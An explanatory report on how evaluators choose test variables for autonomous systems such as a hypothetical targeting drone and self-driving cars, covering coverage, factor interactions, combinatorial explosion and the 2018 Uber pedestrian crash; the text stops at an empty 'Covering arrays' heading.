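# Predicting and verifying autonomous systems in uncertain environments: choosing test variables and the limits of testing

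## What does it mean to predict or verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses and acts towards a goal without continuous human control. Self-driving cars, some underwater survey vehicles and some weapons are examples. Anyone who uses such a machine has to judge beforehand how it will behave, including in untested situations, because no person will be steering it when those situations arise. Engineers and military test organisations ask how they can show that a system does what its designers intended. Lawyers and diplomats, who mostly worry about weapons, ask whether a commander can foresee the consequences of switching a system on. Both groups use the words "reliable" and "predictable", but not always with the same meaning.

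### Autonomy, automation and AI

Autonomy is commonly explained as a loop. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on human control over robotic weapons, divides the loop into three steps: sense, think and act. Sensors take in information about the environment, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without a person stepping in. The action changes what the sensors pick up next, and the loop starts again. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a four-step version (observe, orient, decide, act) that began as a model of military decision-making. The guidebook warns that a small fault early in the loop, such as a miscalibrated sensor, can grow into a serious one by the time the machine acts.

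It helps testers to know which decisions a system makes. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap for Pentagon testers from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, distinguishes three kinds: setting goals or sub-goals, working out the current situation, and selecting the next action. "Decision" here means only a selection among alternatives and implies no awareness. The roadmap also applies autonomy to individual tasks, not to whole machines. For example, a mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and judge which objects are mines, while a person decides whether to disarm them.

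Anti-lock brakes sense how fast each wheel is turning and ease the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. Most people would call this automation, and it counts as automated under the ICRC's scheme, in which an automatic machine repeats fixed actions, an automated one adjusts to feedback, and an autonomous one adds its own analysis of the situation. But the ICRC concedes that there is no clear technical line between automated and autonomous machines. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, base the distinction on the environment instead. They class an assembly-line robot as automated, even if it works independently and intelligently, because the factory controls everything the robot can encounter and engineers can therefore predict all of its behaviour. Porter and colleagues define autonomy far more broadly. They count a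 pressure-triggered landmine as autonomous, though they add that testing one doesn't require revolutionary methods.

The label probably matters less than the dispute suggests. Roads vary enormously, but an anti-lock brake controller receives only a few measurements, and its response to each is fixed and well understood. Testing gets hard when many situations can change what the machine does in ways people understand poorly.

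Autonomy is distinct from artificial intelligence. In the Department of Defense guidebook, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. Either can occur without the other. A program that labels photographs for a human analyst uses AI but controls nothing, while the ICRC reports that existing weapons with autonomy in targeting generally run on simple, rule-based software. The distinction also affects what testers measure. They can score an image classifier by the share of pictures it labels correctly, without considering a particular use, but they have to judge the complete system by how well it performs its mission, which a good classifier score doesn't establish.

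### A drone without a pilot

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. A hypothetical drone will serve as a running example. Its crew launches it with an order to search a 10 km by 10 km square of land for armoured vehicles for 30 minutes. The drone picks its own route. Its software compares the camera images with patterns it has learned from pictures of armoured vehicles, and the drone attacks when the match is close enough. At launch the crew knows the type of target, the search area and the time limit, but not which vehicle the drone will strike, exactly where or when it will strike, or who will be standing nearby.

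A remotely piloted drone over the same square would meet the same surprises, but a person would deal with them as they came. Its testers check that the aircraft flies, that the picture on the screen is clear and that the missile goes where the pilot points it. They do not have to establish how the pilot will interpret a combine harvester half hidden by dust, or respond to a bus that pulls up next to the target. Training, rules of engagement and common sense guide the pilot in such cases, though imperfectly. Leahy and colleagues write that people expect a human decision-maker to take a "reasonable" course of action, and that what is obviously reasonable to a human is very difficult to write down as requirements for a machine.

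Without the pilot, software has to make each of those judgements, and somebody has to specify that behaviour and somebody else has to test it. The Department of Defense calls the lack of continuous operator control a key challenge in testing autonomous systems, and notes that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Human operators are also fallible. The ICRC describes operators who trust the machine too much, and air-defence systems under human supervision that shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could deactivate them. But operators can respond to things that no one listed in advance. A supervised machine's good record may owe a lot to that ability, so it is weak evidence of how the machine would perform alone. Porter and colleagues make a similar point about trials. If a human intervenes during a test, the test does not show what the system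 can do without an operator, but removing the human means the test cannot show how well an operator can intervene.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification. Engineers can sometimes do this by mathematical proof, but for complex systems they more often prove things about a simplified model or run large numbers of real or simulated trials. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. This requirement specifies a quantity, a threshold and a set of conditions, but nobody can check it directly without putting unverified cars on the road for a very long time. Engineers therefore break it down into requirements on the sensors, the brakes and the control software, and then have to show that meeting these together satisfies the original requirement.

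Validation means checking whether the system, and the specification itself, suit the real task and environment. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to recognise 95% of armoured vehicles at 2 km in daylight, and trials confirm that it does. The drone has passed verification. But some armies operate armoured ambulances, which the laws of war protect. A drone that attacks one has still met its specification. The error is in the specification, so further checking against it would not have revealed the problem.

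### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system performs without failure under stated conditions. Mesmer (2025), who collected definitions from 197 articles in fields from engineering to theatre, quotes the US Defense Department's definition, which treats reliability as a probability over a specific interval and under specified conditions. A reliability figure means little without those conditions. Suppose the drone completes 99% of its missions without failure over open ground but only 60% over woodland. If nine missions in ten take place over open ground, its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 95%. If the missions are split evenly, the same drone with the same software has a reliability of just under 80%. Engineers call the expected mix of conditions in real use the operational profile. The figure also depends on what counts as a failure, and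 a single figure can combine events as different as a crash, a missed tank and an attack on a tractor.

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, or what will result, in a particular situation. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, reduce it to the question of what an AI system will do. They include correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, since a system can also surprise its users by doing something right.

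The ICRC distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome of using the system in given circumstances. An anti-personnel landmine can be predictable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. It may reliably go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and this process is simple to understand. But the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when, and the ICRC connects the 1997 treaty ban on these mines to that unpredictability. The ICRC's second example is a loitering weapon, something between a missile and a drone, that circles until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dives on the source. The user may know precisely which signal triggers it and still not know which radar it will hit, or whether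 there are civilians nearby. The example drone is similar, but its trigger is much less definite than a radar signal.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides unpredictability more finely, into technical, operational and outcome unpredictability. Technical unpredictability concerns performance, such as whether the drone will recognise vehicles as well on the day as it did in testing. Operational unpredictability concerns individual actions, such as which way the drone turns at the river and which vehicle it picks. Outcome unpredictability concerns the effects, including who gets hurt. Good test results bear most directly on technical unpredictability. A drone could match its test scores exactly and its crew could still be unable to predict its next move, because that move depends on what is in the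 square.

A machine's predictability varies with its environment and with the people trying to predict its behaviour, so it is not a fixed property like weight. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, call predictability neither static nor universally measurable.

This is why a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, can be unpredictable to its users. The drone's route planner might contain no randomness, but on one flight a gust pushes the aircraft 20 metres to the left, a different object enters the camera's view first, and the whole route diverges from there. An engineer with the code and a recording of the inputs could replay the flight perfectly the next day, but the crew could not have foreseen it because they had neither the inputs nor the time. Even a simple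 program can be hard to predict. Leahy and colleagues cite work by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showing that seemingly complex behaviour can emerge when quite simple machines interact with their surroundings. Conversely, an artillery shell that fails to explode one time in twenty is not very reliable, but its users know what to expect from it.

A reliable system can also fail in a way that nobody foresaw. Suppose the drone passes 98% of its trials, all of them in summer. Its software relies on the contrast between a warm engine and its background, which works well in July. In January, over frozen fields, a milk tanker with a hot engine stands out more sharply than any tank did in the trials, and the drone attacks it. The 98% figure was accurate, but only for summer. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, lists "latent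 failure modes" among the problems that weapons with AI will share with self-driving cars. The tanker attack is an example, because the fault was in the software all along but appeared only in cold weather. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate.

Understanding the process still helps. Porter and colleagues compare the pressure mine with an imaginary mine that combines several sensors to identify its victim. Both make the same decision, and testers would score both on how well they tell valid targets from invalid ones. But because testers know exactly what sets off the pressure mine, they can infer how it will behave in mud or frost without trying every case. With an opaque system, or black box, they can't infer this and have to measure it.

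### Chance and ignorance

"Uncertainty" can mean chance variation or lack of knowledge. Statisticians call chance variation aleatory uncertainty. If the crew flies the drone past the same tank ten times in what looks like the same light, sensor noise and small air movements may cause it to miss the tank once. Some software adds further variation. Cummings warns that generative AI can bring uncontrolled non-determinism into a weapon, and considers it highly unsuitable for that use partly for this reason. Lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Nobody knows how the drone will treat a vehicle under a new type of camouflage net, because nobody has shown it one. The result may not be random at all, and the drone might miss the vehicle every time.

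Repeating a trial improves the estimate of how often chance will spoil the result, but a thousand more trials in summer would have revealed nothing about the milk tanker. To reduce ignorance, testers have to change the conditions, and they need some idea of which ones to change. Leahy and colleagues worry most about "unknown unknowns", features of the environment that designers neither anticipated nor understood. They expect trouble particularly where a system works in a setting other than the one it was designed for, where the setting changes over time, or where the system itself changes it. The drone changes its setting with its first attack. Smoke drifts over the square, drivers scatter or hide, and the drone's software must then interpret the altered scene.

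### The vocabulary of a test

A factor is a variable that test designers include in a test because it may change the system's behaviour. For the drone, factors could include time of day and the amount of dust in the air. A factor's levels are the values at which designers test it, such as dawn, noon, dusk and night for time of day. Its range is the full set of values it can take in use. The levels are always a sample from the range. In this example, four times of day represent the full 24 hours.

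Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of tanks in clear air at noon. A low sun alone reduces this to 90%, and dust alone to 85%. Together they reduce it to 40%, because low sunlight on dust produces glare. If the two effects had merely added up, the figure would have been 80%. Testers who varied one factor at a time would see only the drops to 90% and 85%.

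The state space is every combination of environment, system and mission conditions that could occur. For the drone, these conditions include the weather, the terrain, a scratched lens, a low battery and the number of minutes left to search. The state space grows very quickly as factors are added. One way to reduce it is to set operating limits, which are the stated conditions within which a system is approved for use.

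The state space is also much larger than the machine's internal model of the world. Porter and colleagues explain that any decision-maker represents only the variables that seem relevant to its task. An airline pilot, for example, tracks altitude and airspeed but ignores the rotation of the earth. The representation can be wrong because it omits a variable that matters or gives a variable the wrong value. The drone's software may have no variable for snow, but snow will still affect its behavior by changing the images it receives. Testers therefore cannot build their list of factors from the software's variables alone.

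Coverage is the share of the relevant state space that testing has examined, by a stated measure. The same tests can have very different coverage under different measures. Suppose testers choose three kinds of terrain, four times of day, and either clear or dusty air, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Four well-chosen flights can include every terrain, time of day and air condition at least once, so the testers could truthfully report covering 100% of the levels (the individual values of each variable). Those flights would cover 4 of the 24 combinations, or about 17%.

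## How do evaluators decide which variables matter?

The count of 24 combinations for the drone was based on the assumption that terrain, time of day and dust were the right variables. Testers who chose wind, battery charge and the number of decoys instead would have counted different combinations and could have reported equally good coverage, so the value of a coverage figure depends on which variables the testers chose.

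Evaluators normally start with the mission and work down to the variables. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that testers find out what stakeholders are worried about, break the mission and the system into parts, and list the relevant inputs and outputs. Testers then build a test matrix, which is the table of conditions they will run.

### Breaking down the mission and the system

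Evaluators break down a mission by asking what the system has to do, where, when, with whom and how. The "how" needs more attention than it does with a crewed machine. The drone might find its tank by flying across the approach path of friendly helicopters, which any pilot would know to avoid without an order. Plans written for people leave out such assumptions because people infer them, so the Department wants them made explicit for designers and testers. Each assumption can become a factor. For example, "The pilot will turn back if our own troops enter the square" becomes a variable for the number of friendly vehicles present.

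Testers then divide the system into sensors, perception, planning and control. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a register that lists each autonomous capability's internal components, such as sensors and code, and its external ones, such as networks and instructions from users. Such a register would help testers find variables they would miss if they considered only conditions such as weather. If the drone downloads its map, for example, the age of the map is an input. Testers also need to test the parts together, because one can disturb another. The guidebook's example is an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor.

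The outputs testers record matter as much as the inputs they vary. If they record only whether the drone hit an armoured vehicle, a factor that endangers bystanders but doesn't change the hit rate will look unimportant. They would also want to record attacks on the wrong objects, the number of people near each impact, and time spent outside the square.

### Making "avoid civilians" measurable

Testers also need to know what counts as success. The guidebook describes engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects, it can't touch the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, an unlisted object may still appear in the workspace. Or they may delete everything except a broad statement of the goal, because the rest seems untestable, and the designer then has to guess what is required.

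"Avoid civilians" has the same problem. If the drone's engineers write that it must not attack when anyone is within 50 metres of the aim point, the rule forbids nearly every attack the drone is meant to make, because tanks have crews. Exempting people inside armoured vehicles would fix this, but it would also remove protection from anyone inside an armoured ambulance.

A workable version might read, "In daylight, the drone shall detect at least 99 of every 100 people who are outside vehicles, within 50 metres of the aim point and visible from the air, at least five seconds before release, and shall not release if it detects one." Testers can check this with dummies at measured distances. Each qualifying phrase also points to a variable, such as light, distance or how much of a person the camera can see, so evaluators can use a well-written requirement to draft their list of factors.

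The measurable version is narrower than the original order. It leaves out people indoors and doesn't distinguish a soldier standing beside the tank from a farmer. Conn and colleagues ask whether software that targets people can recognize that someone is wounded or surrendering, and counting detected dummies doesn't test this. The drone could pass verification against this requirement and still fail validation.

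### Choosing factors at the right level

The guidebook sorts conditions outside the machine into five groups: weather, terrain, background and clutter, threats, and teammates. Weather includes temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. The Department warns that coverage is harder to achieve when testers define input variables at too high or too low a level.

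"Visibility" is an example of a variable defined at too high a level, because it covers at least five others: fog, dust, light, obstruction and the state of the lens. Weather stations report it as a distance, which describes how clear the air is. Suppose it is 2 km on two test days, once because of fog and once because of dust. The drone recognises 85% of tanks in the fog but only 40% in the dust, because a low sun is lighting the dust up. A tester who recorded only "visibility: 2 km" on both days would conclude that the drone was erratic. On a clear night, the station would report excellent visibility even though there is hardly any light. Trees can hide a tank, and rain can wet the lens, without changing the station's reading much.

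Testers can also choose variables that are too low-level. The drone's software receives pixel values, so a tester could treat the brightness of each pixel as a factor. A one-megapixel camera would then produce a million factors, and no crew could find out their values before launch. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) give another reason to avoid this. A machine's movements depend on its earlier sensor readings and affect its later ones, so testers can't choose a stream of images freely and expect it to be consistent. Elimelech and colleagues instead treat the environment as the test input and let a simulation generate the sensor readings.

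The table below lists 20 example factors for the drone, most of which testers could set or at least measure. The last two describe the drone's own condition, which the guidebook's five groups do not include.

| Group | Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog (distance visible) | 10 km, 5 km, 2 km, 500 m |
| Weather | Dust in the air | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Weather | Height of the sun | below horizon, 5°, 30°, 60° |
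| Weather | Precipitation | none, light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Weather | Wind speed | 0, 5, 10, 15 m/s |
| Terrain | Ground cover | bare earth, crops, scrub, woodland |
| Terrain | Snow on the ground | none, patchy, thin, deep |
| Terrain | Ground temperature | −10, 5, 20, 40 °C |
| Clutter | Civilian vehicles in the square | 0, 5, 20, 100 |
| Clutter | People within 50 m of the target | 0, 1, 5, 20 |
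| Clutter | Share of the target hidden | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
| Clutter | Similar-looking object nearby | none, tractor, milk tanker, armoured ambulance |
| Threats | Camouflage | none, paint, net, net with branches |
| Threats | Decoys | 0, 1, 3, 10 |
| Threats | Jamming of satellite navigation | none, weak, intermittent, complete |
| Threats | Target's engine | running, off 1 hour, off 4 hours, off overnight |
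| Teammates | Friendly vehicles in the square | 0, 1, 5, 20 |
| Teammates | Other friendly drones | 0, 1, 3, 10 |
| The drone | Camera lens | clean, dusty, wet, scratched |
| The drone | Search time left | 30, 20, 10, 2 minutes |

Even this short list allows about 1.1 trillion combinations. For factors such as fog, testers can take the range from weather records and set test levels at both ends and wherever they expect the system's behaviour to change. No equivalent record exists for decoys, because the enemy decides how many to use. The Department advises against spending effort on conditions where the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, since these tests yield little useful evidence. If early simulations show that the drone recognises nearly everything when visibility is 5 km and nearly nothing when it is 500 m, testers should set more of the levels between those two.

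Physics usually justifies estimating how a brake or a lens will perform between tested levels of a variable. But according to the guidebook, machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs. If the drone recognises 80% of tanks at 2 km and 60% at 1 km, it will not necessarily recognise 70% at 1.5 km. Estimating between categories is even harder, because there is nothing between a tractor and a milk tanker. Even if the drone correctly ignores both, it might not ignore a combine harvester.

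### Describing an environment with a variable number of objects

Elimelech and colleagues distinguish between variables like fog and variables like civilian vehicles, which the table lists in the same way, with one row each. In their formal description, an environment type is the set of variables needed to describe the surroundings, and an environment state is one complete set of values for those variables. Some of the variables are parameters, which are essential and affect the system wherever it is, like fog over the whole square. The others are elements, which are optional and which the system may observe only from certain places, like a lorry behind a barn. Elements belong to collections, which need not have a preset number of members.

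Their worked example is a car on a track with obstacles. The track has three parameters: its curve (a function), its start and end points, and its width. Each obstacle is a circle described by three numbers (x, y, r) for its position and radius, so n obstacles need 3n numbers. A track with two obstacles and a track with 20 therefore don't have the same number of variables. If *env* is the environment state and ξ is the state of the car (its position, heading, steering angle and speed), the model is:

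z = h(ξ, *env*)  
u = g(z)  
dξ/dt = f(ξ, u, *env*)

The sensor reading z depends on both the car and its surroundings. The controller g turns that reading into a command u, and f describes how the car then moves. The environment appears in the first and third lines, so an environmental factor can interfere with the sensing or the motion. Fog would change what the sensor measures, while a patch of ice might change only how the car responds to the brakes.

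Suppose each vehicle in the drone's square needs five numbers to describe it: two coordinates, type, heading and speed. Twenty civilian vehicles then need 100 numbers, but the table records only the level "20". It would count 20 vehicles in a car park 3 km from the tank and 20 in a traffic jam around the tank as the same condition. The Department makes a related point, describing differences in quantity, distance, frequency and timing as, in effect, different inputs.

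Elimelech and colleagues also define the environment to include anything external that can affect the system *or the specification*. A family sheltering behind the tank, out of the camera's view, doesn't affect what the drone does, but it greatly affects whether the attack was acceptable. Testers who listed only the variables that change the drone's behaviour would omit the family.

Engineers of automated road vehicles have standardised lists of operating conditions. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of these conditions. Manufacturers can use it to define an operational design domain, the conditions within which they intend the vehicle to function. The taxonomy has static attributes, such as road geometry and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and other traffic.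 PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving, instead used six layers: the road, its fixed infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information.

These schemes divide the world differently from the formal model. Weather is dynamic in the ISO scheme because it changes, but Elimelech and colleagues would normally treat it as a parameter because it applies everywhere. A junction is static in the ISO scheme, but a road network can have any number of junctions, so in the formal model they could form a collection of elements. A taxonomy helps testers because two teams can use the same names, and because they can notice an empty branch and ask why it is empty. It is less useful to the drone's testers, because road engineers design for places where hardly anyone is trying to disguise a vehicle.

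### Marking interactions and screening factors

Testers next mark the factors they suspect interact. A presentation at a workshop of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives two examples from road accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that required both conditions. In the other, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of a combination of rain, the direction of the sun and the angle of the car.

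Evaluators can find likely interactions by tracing which factors affect the same component. Fog, dust, sun height, camouflage and the state of the lens all alter the camera image, so any two of them might interact. The 20 factors form 190 pairs, few enough for engineers to discuss one by one.

Screening then removes factors that have little effect. The Department recommends design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a limited number of tests. In a typical screening experiment, testers use only two levels of each factor and vary all the factors at once in a planned pattern. A standard pattern of 24 runs can handle up to 23 factors. Each factor is at its low level in 12 runs and its high level in the other 12, with the remaining factors balanced across the two halves, so the difference between the two averages estimates its effect. If each run consists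 of 50 simulated passes over a tank, each average comes from 600 passes. With recognition at around 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or about 2.3 percentage points, so a ten-point effect would stand out clearly but a two-point effect would not.

Comparing averages can also hide a large effect. Suppose snow raises recognition from 80% to 95% when the tank's engine is running, because the heat stands out, and lowers it from 80% to 65% when the engine has been off overnight. Averaged over both engine states, recognition is 80% with or without snow. Testers who looked only at the averages would drop snow from the list, even though it changes recognition by 15 points in either case. They therefore need to mark suspected interactions before screening and run extra tests on them.

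Which variables appear to matter also depends on which output testers measure. If a factor raises the rate of attacks on wrong objects from zero to one in 500, the 600 passes at its high level would produce about one such attack, which testers could easily attribute to chance.

The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of quick tests on individual components, to narrow down the conditions for slower, more realistic tests. If the realistic results disagree with the batch results, the usual reason is a flaw in the batch's models or assumptions, and testers should fix it and repeat the work. This comparison can reveal flaws only for conditions that reach the realistic tests. For example, if the simulator draws dust as a grey haze that doesn't scatter sunlight, dust and low sun won't interact in it, and testers may discard that combination before trying it outdoors.

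### Omitted variables

The 20-factor table includes the height of the sun but not the direction of the camera relative to the sun. Suppose the test range lies west of the launch site and the low-sun trials all take place at dawn. Every flight then has the sun behind it, and the testers record a 90% recognition rate. The rate would be only 50% if the drone flew into the sun. If half of its real flights face the sun, its actual recognition rate is 70%.

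Choosing the heading at random would have kept the average unbiased even if nobody had suspected that heading mattered. The results would also have looked suspicious, with some flights near 90% and others near 50% under apparently identical conditions. But testers can randomise only over the conditions available to them, which at a desert range in July do not include snow.

One of the important variables in a fatal 2018 crash was inside the software. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car under automated control killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second account from the car's data.

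The software used an object's recent movement and a goal typical of its class to predict the object's path. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians.

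The software in Uber's car never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, and it mostly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited a second before braking, because Uber had added a delay out of concern about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

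The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as one contributing factor. It also found that the company had not adequately managed the anticipated risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

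A tester working from a road taxonomy could have varied whether a pedestrian was near a crossing, but would have had no reason to vary how often the software changed an object's label, because that isn't part of a description of a street. A trial with an easily recognised pedestrian might have gone well, because the label would have stayed the same and the software could have used her movement to predict her path. Accident records would not have helped either, because the ten-year crash history for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. Pedestrians did use the area. A one-day count after the crash found 66 there, although a nearby musical event may have raised the number.

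Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own assessment of a single known scenario, but it suggests that engineers could fix the failure once they knew which variable to look at.

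### Failures that are certain but unforeseeable

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel argues that better lists can never remove all such failures. An autonomous system can be expected to perform as it did in testing only if the data it collects in use are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. But battlefield data will always vary more than that limited sample, according to a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The system will therefore encounter data unlike anything in the sample. Some of those data will make it fail, but nobody can predict which, because they are missing from the sample. UNIDIR (2021) calls these failures "known unknowns".

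A failure can be nearly certain even when no one can identify its cause beforehand. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 contains a mismatch that makes the drone attack the wrong object, and the mismatch is different every time. Over 5,000 independent encounters, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

Popular Science describes a 2020 video demonstration of a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know about an error like that can watch for it. The article contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes several radiators close together for people. If testing never revealed that error, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

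The argument is strong for a system's failures as a whole, at least over long use in a varied environment, but weaker for any single failure. Unfamiliar data don't always cause an error, and testers have to measure how often they do. A particular failure may also be possible to anticipate, since someone did think of the radiators, and the drone's testers could now add a row for clusters of warm objects. That would deal with one failure but leave an unknown number of others. Holland Michel also calls autonomous systems unique in this respect, which seems overstated. Bridges and aircraft have failed in ways their designers did not foresee, though an aircraft usually has a pilot who can respond.

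### Can anyone show that a factor list is complete?

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to collect every concern about autonomous weapons that they could find. Working for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre, they and their colleagues extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of these weapons. After removing duplicates and items outside their scope, they had 565 questions in 13 categories, including command and control, the presence of protected people and objects, and mission duration and geographic extent. Most of the questions are not test factors because they concern risks in general, but the team faced the same problem of knowing when to stop.

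Stumborg and colleagues call the ability to recognise an act of surrender clearly important in many scenarios, but it appeared in only two of the documents. They could have missed it with a slightly different reading list. They also deleted concerns they had found that were not measurable, testable or otherwise actionable. They acknowledge that a very small team could not capture everything, and they asked outside experts to check the result, though some of the experts' comments conflicted.

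If two teams list factors independently, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many factors both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 factors for the drone, a second team lists 30, and 24 factors are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the factors that matter, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams listed 46, so they missed about four. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every factor is equally easy to think of. Engineers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, so their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

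Evaluators can also check their list of variables against test results. If results under the same listed conditions vary more than chance would explain, an unlisted variable is probably affecting them. But consistent results don't show that the list is complete, because an unlisted variable may have stayed constant throughout the tests. In the dawn flights, for example, the sun was always behind the drone, so the sun's direction added no variation to the results.

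None of these methods can prove that a list of variables is complete for an open environment. A proof would need a full description of everything that could affect the system or the acceptability of what it does, and testers cannot be sure they have one. A list can be complete for a simulation, because programmers wrote every variable into it, and perhaps nearly complete for a factory cell whose operators control what enters. For the drone, testers can predict its results in an unfamiliar place and then fly it there. A new place changes many variables that nobody listed, so a wrong prediction is a good sign that one of them matters. A correct prediction is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because the next place may differ in some other way.

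## Why do combinations of variables outrun any test programme?

Even if testers could list every variable that matters, they could not try every combination. If each of k factors can take any of v levels, there are vᵏ combinations, because every level of one factor can occur with every level of the others. The drone's 20 factors, at four levels each, give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion combinations. A simulator that completed 1,000 runs a second would need about 35 years to try them all, and a crew flying ten real missions a day would need about 300 million years.

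More computing power doesn't help for long. A thousand such simulators would finish in 13 days, but five more four-level factors would multiply the count by 1,024 and bring the time back to about 35 years. Giving each of the original 20 factors five levels instead of four would raise the count to 95 trillion, 87 times as many. Running each combination only once also would not show how often chance spoils the result.

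In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the billions to trillions. If anything, this estimate seems low, because fifteen factors with four levels each already give a billion combinations, and the guidebook names ten factors for weather alone. The Department expects fast simulations to run trillions of scenarios, but only with simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy. It concludes that comprehensive testing of a whole system is effectively impossible because the system and the world can interact in too many ways.

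### Sequences of events

Each of the 1.1 trillion combinations describes a scene in which nothing changes. One factor in the drone's table, the number of people within 50 metres of the target, has four levels (0, 1, 5 and 20). If testers record that number once a minute during the 30-minute search, there are 4³⁰ possible histories, more than a quintillion. Most are unrealistic, with crowds appearing and vanishing from one minute to the next. But even if the number can only stay the same or move one level up or down each minute, about 5 trillion histories remain, over four times the number of static combinations of all 20 factors.

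The order of events matters whenever a machine's memory affects what it does. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label, so its prediction depended on the sequence of labels as well as on where she was. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018) considers combinations of a machine's current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action. It calls the result a "state-space explosion" and concludes that nobody could ever test even a representative sample. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to test, because the same input can later produce a different result (Song, Engström and Runeson, *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

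### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Statisticians have long dealt with a milder version of this problem by running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, as in the 24-run screening pattern described earlier. The reduction in runs depends on an assumption about interactions, which is easiest to see in a very small case.

Suppose testers want to study dust, a low sun and a wet lens, each at two levels. There are eight combinations, but the testers can afford only four flights. They choose these:

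| Dust | Sun | Lens | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | high | wet | 95% |
| none | low | clean | 90% |
| heavy | high | clean | 85% |
| heavy | low | wet | 40% |

The design is balanced, since each level of each factor appears twice, once with each level of every other factor. Suppose also that a wet lens makes no difference, and that the 40% comes entirely from low sunlight on dust. The two flights with a wet lens average 67.5% and the two with a clean lens average 87.5%, so the testers would blame the lens for a 20-point drop that it did not cause. In these four flights the lens is wet exactly when dust and low sun are both present or both absent, so the testers cannot separate the effect of the lens from the interaction between dust and sun, a problem statisticians call confounding.

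The other four flights would expose the mistake. Testers skip them because, in many physical processes, single factors have the largest effects, pairs add a little, and interactions among three or more factors add almost nothing. Where this pattern holds, a fraction of the runs gives nearly all the information. It doesn't hold for glare, which involves a large interaction between two factors, and testers who didn't already suspect that interaction would get no warning from the four flights they flew.

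### Covering arrays

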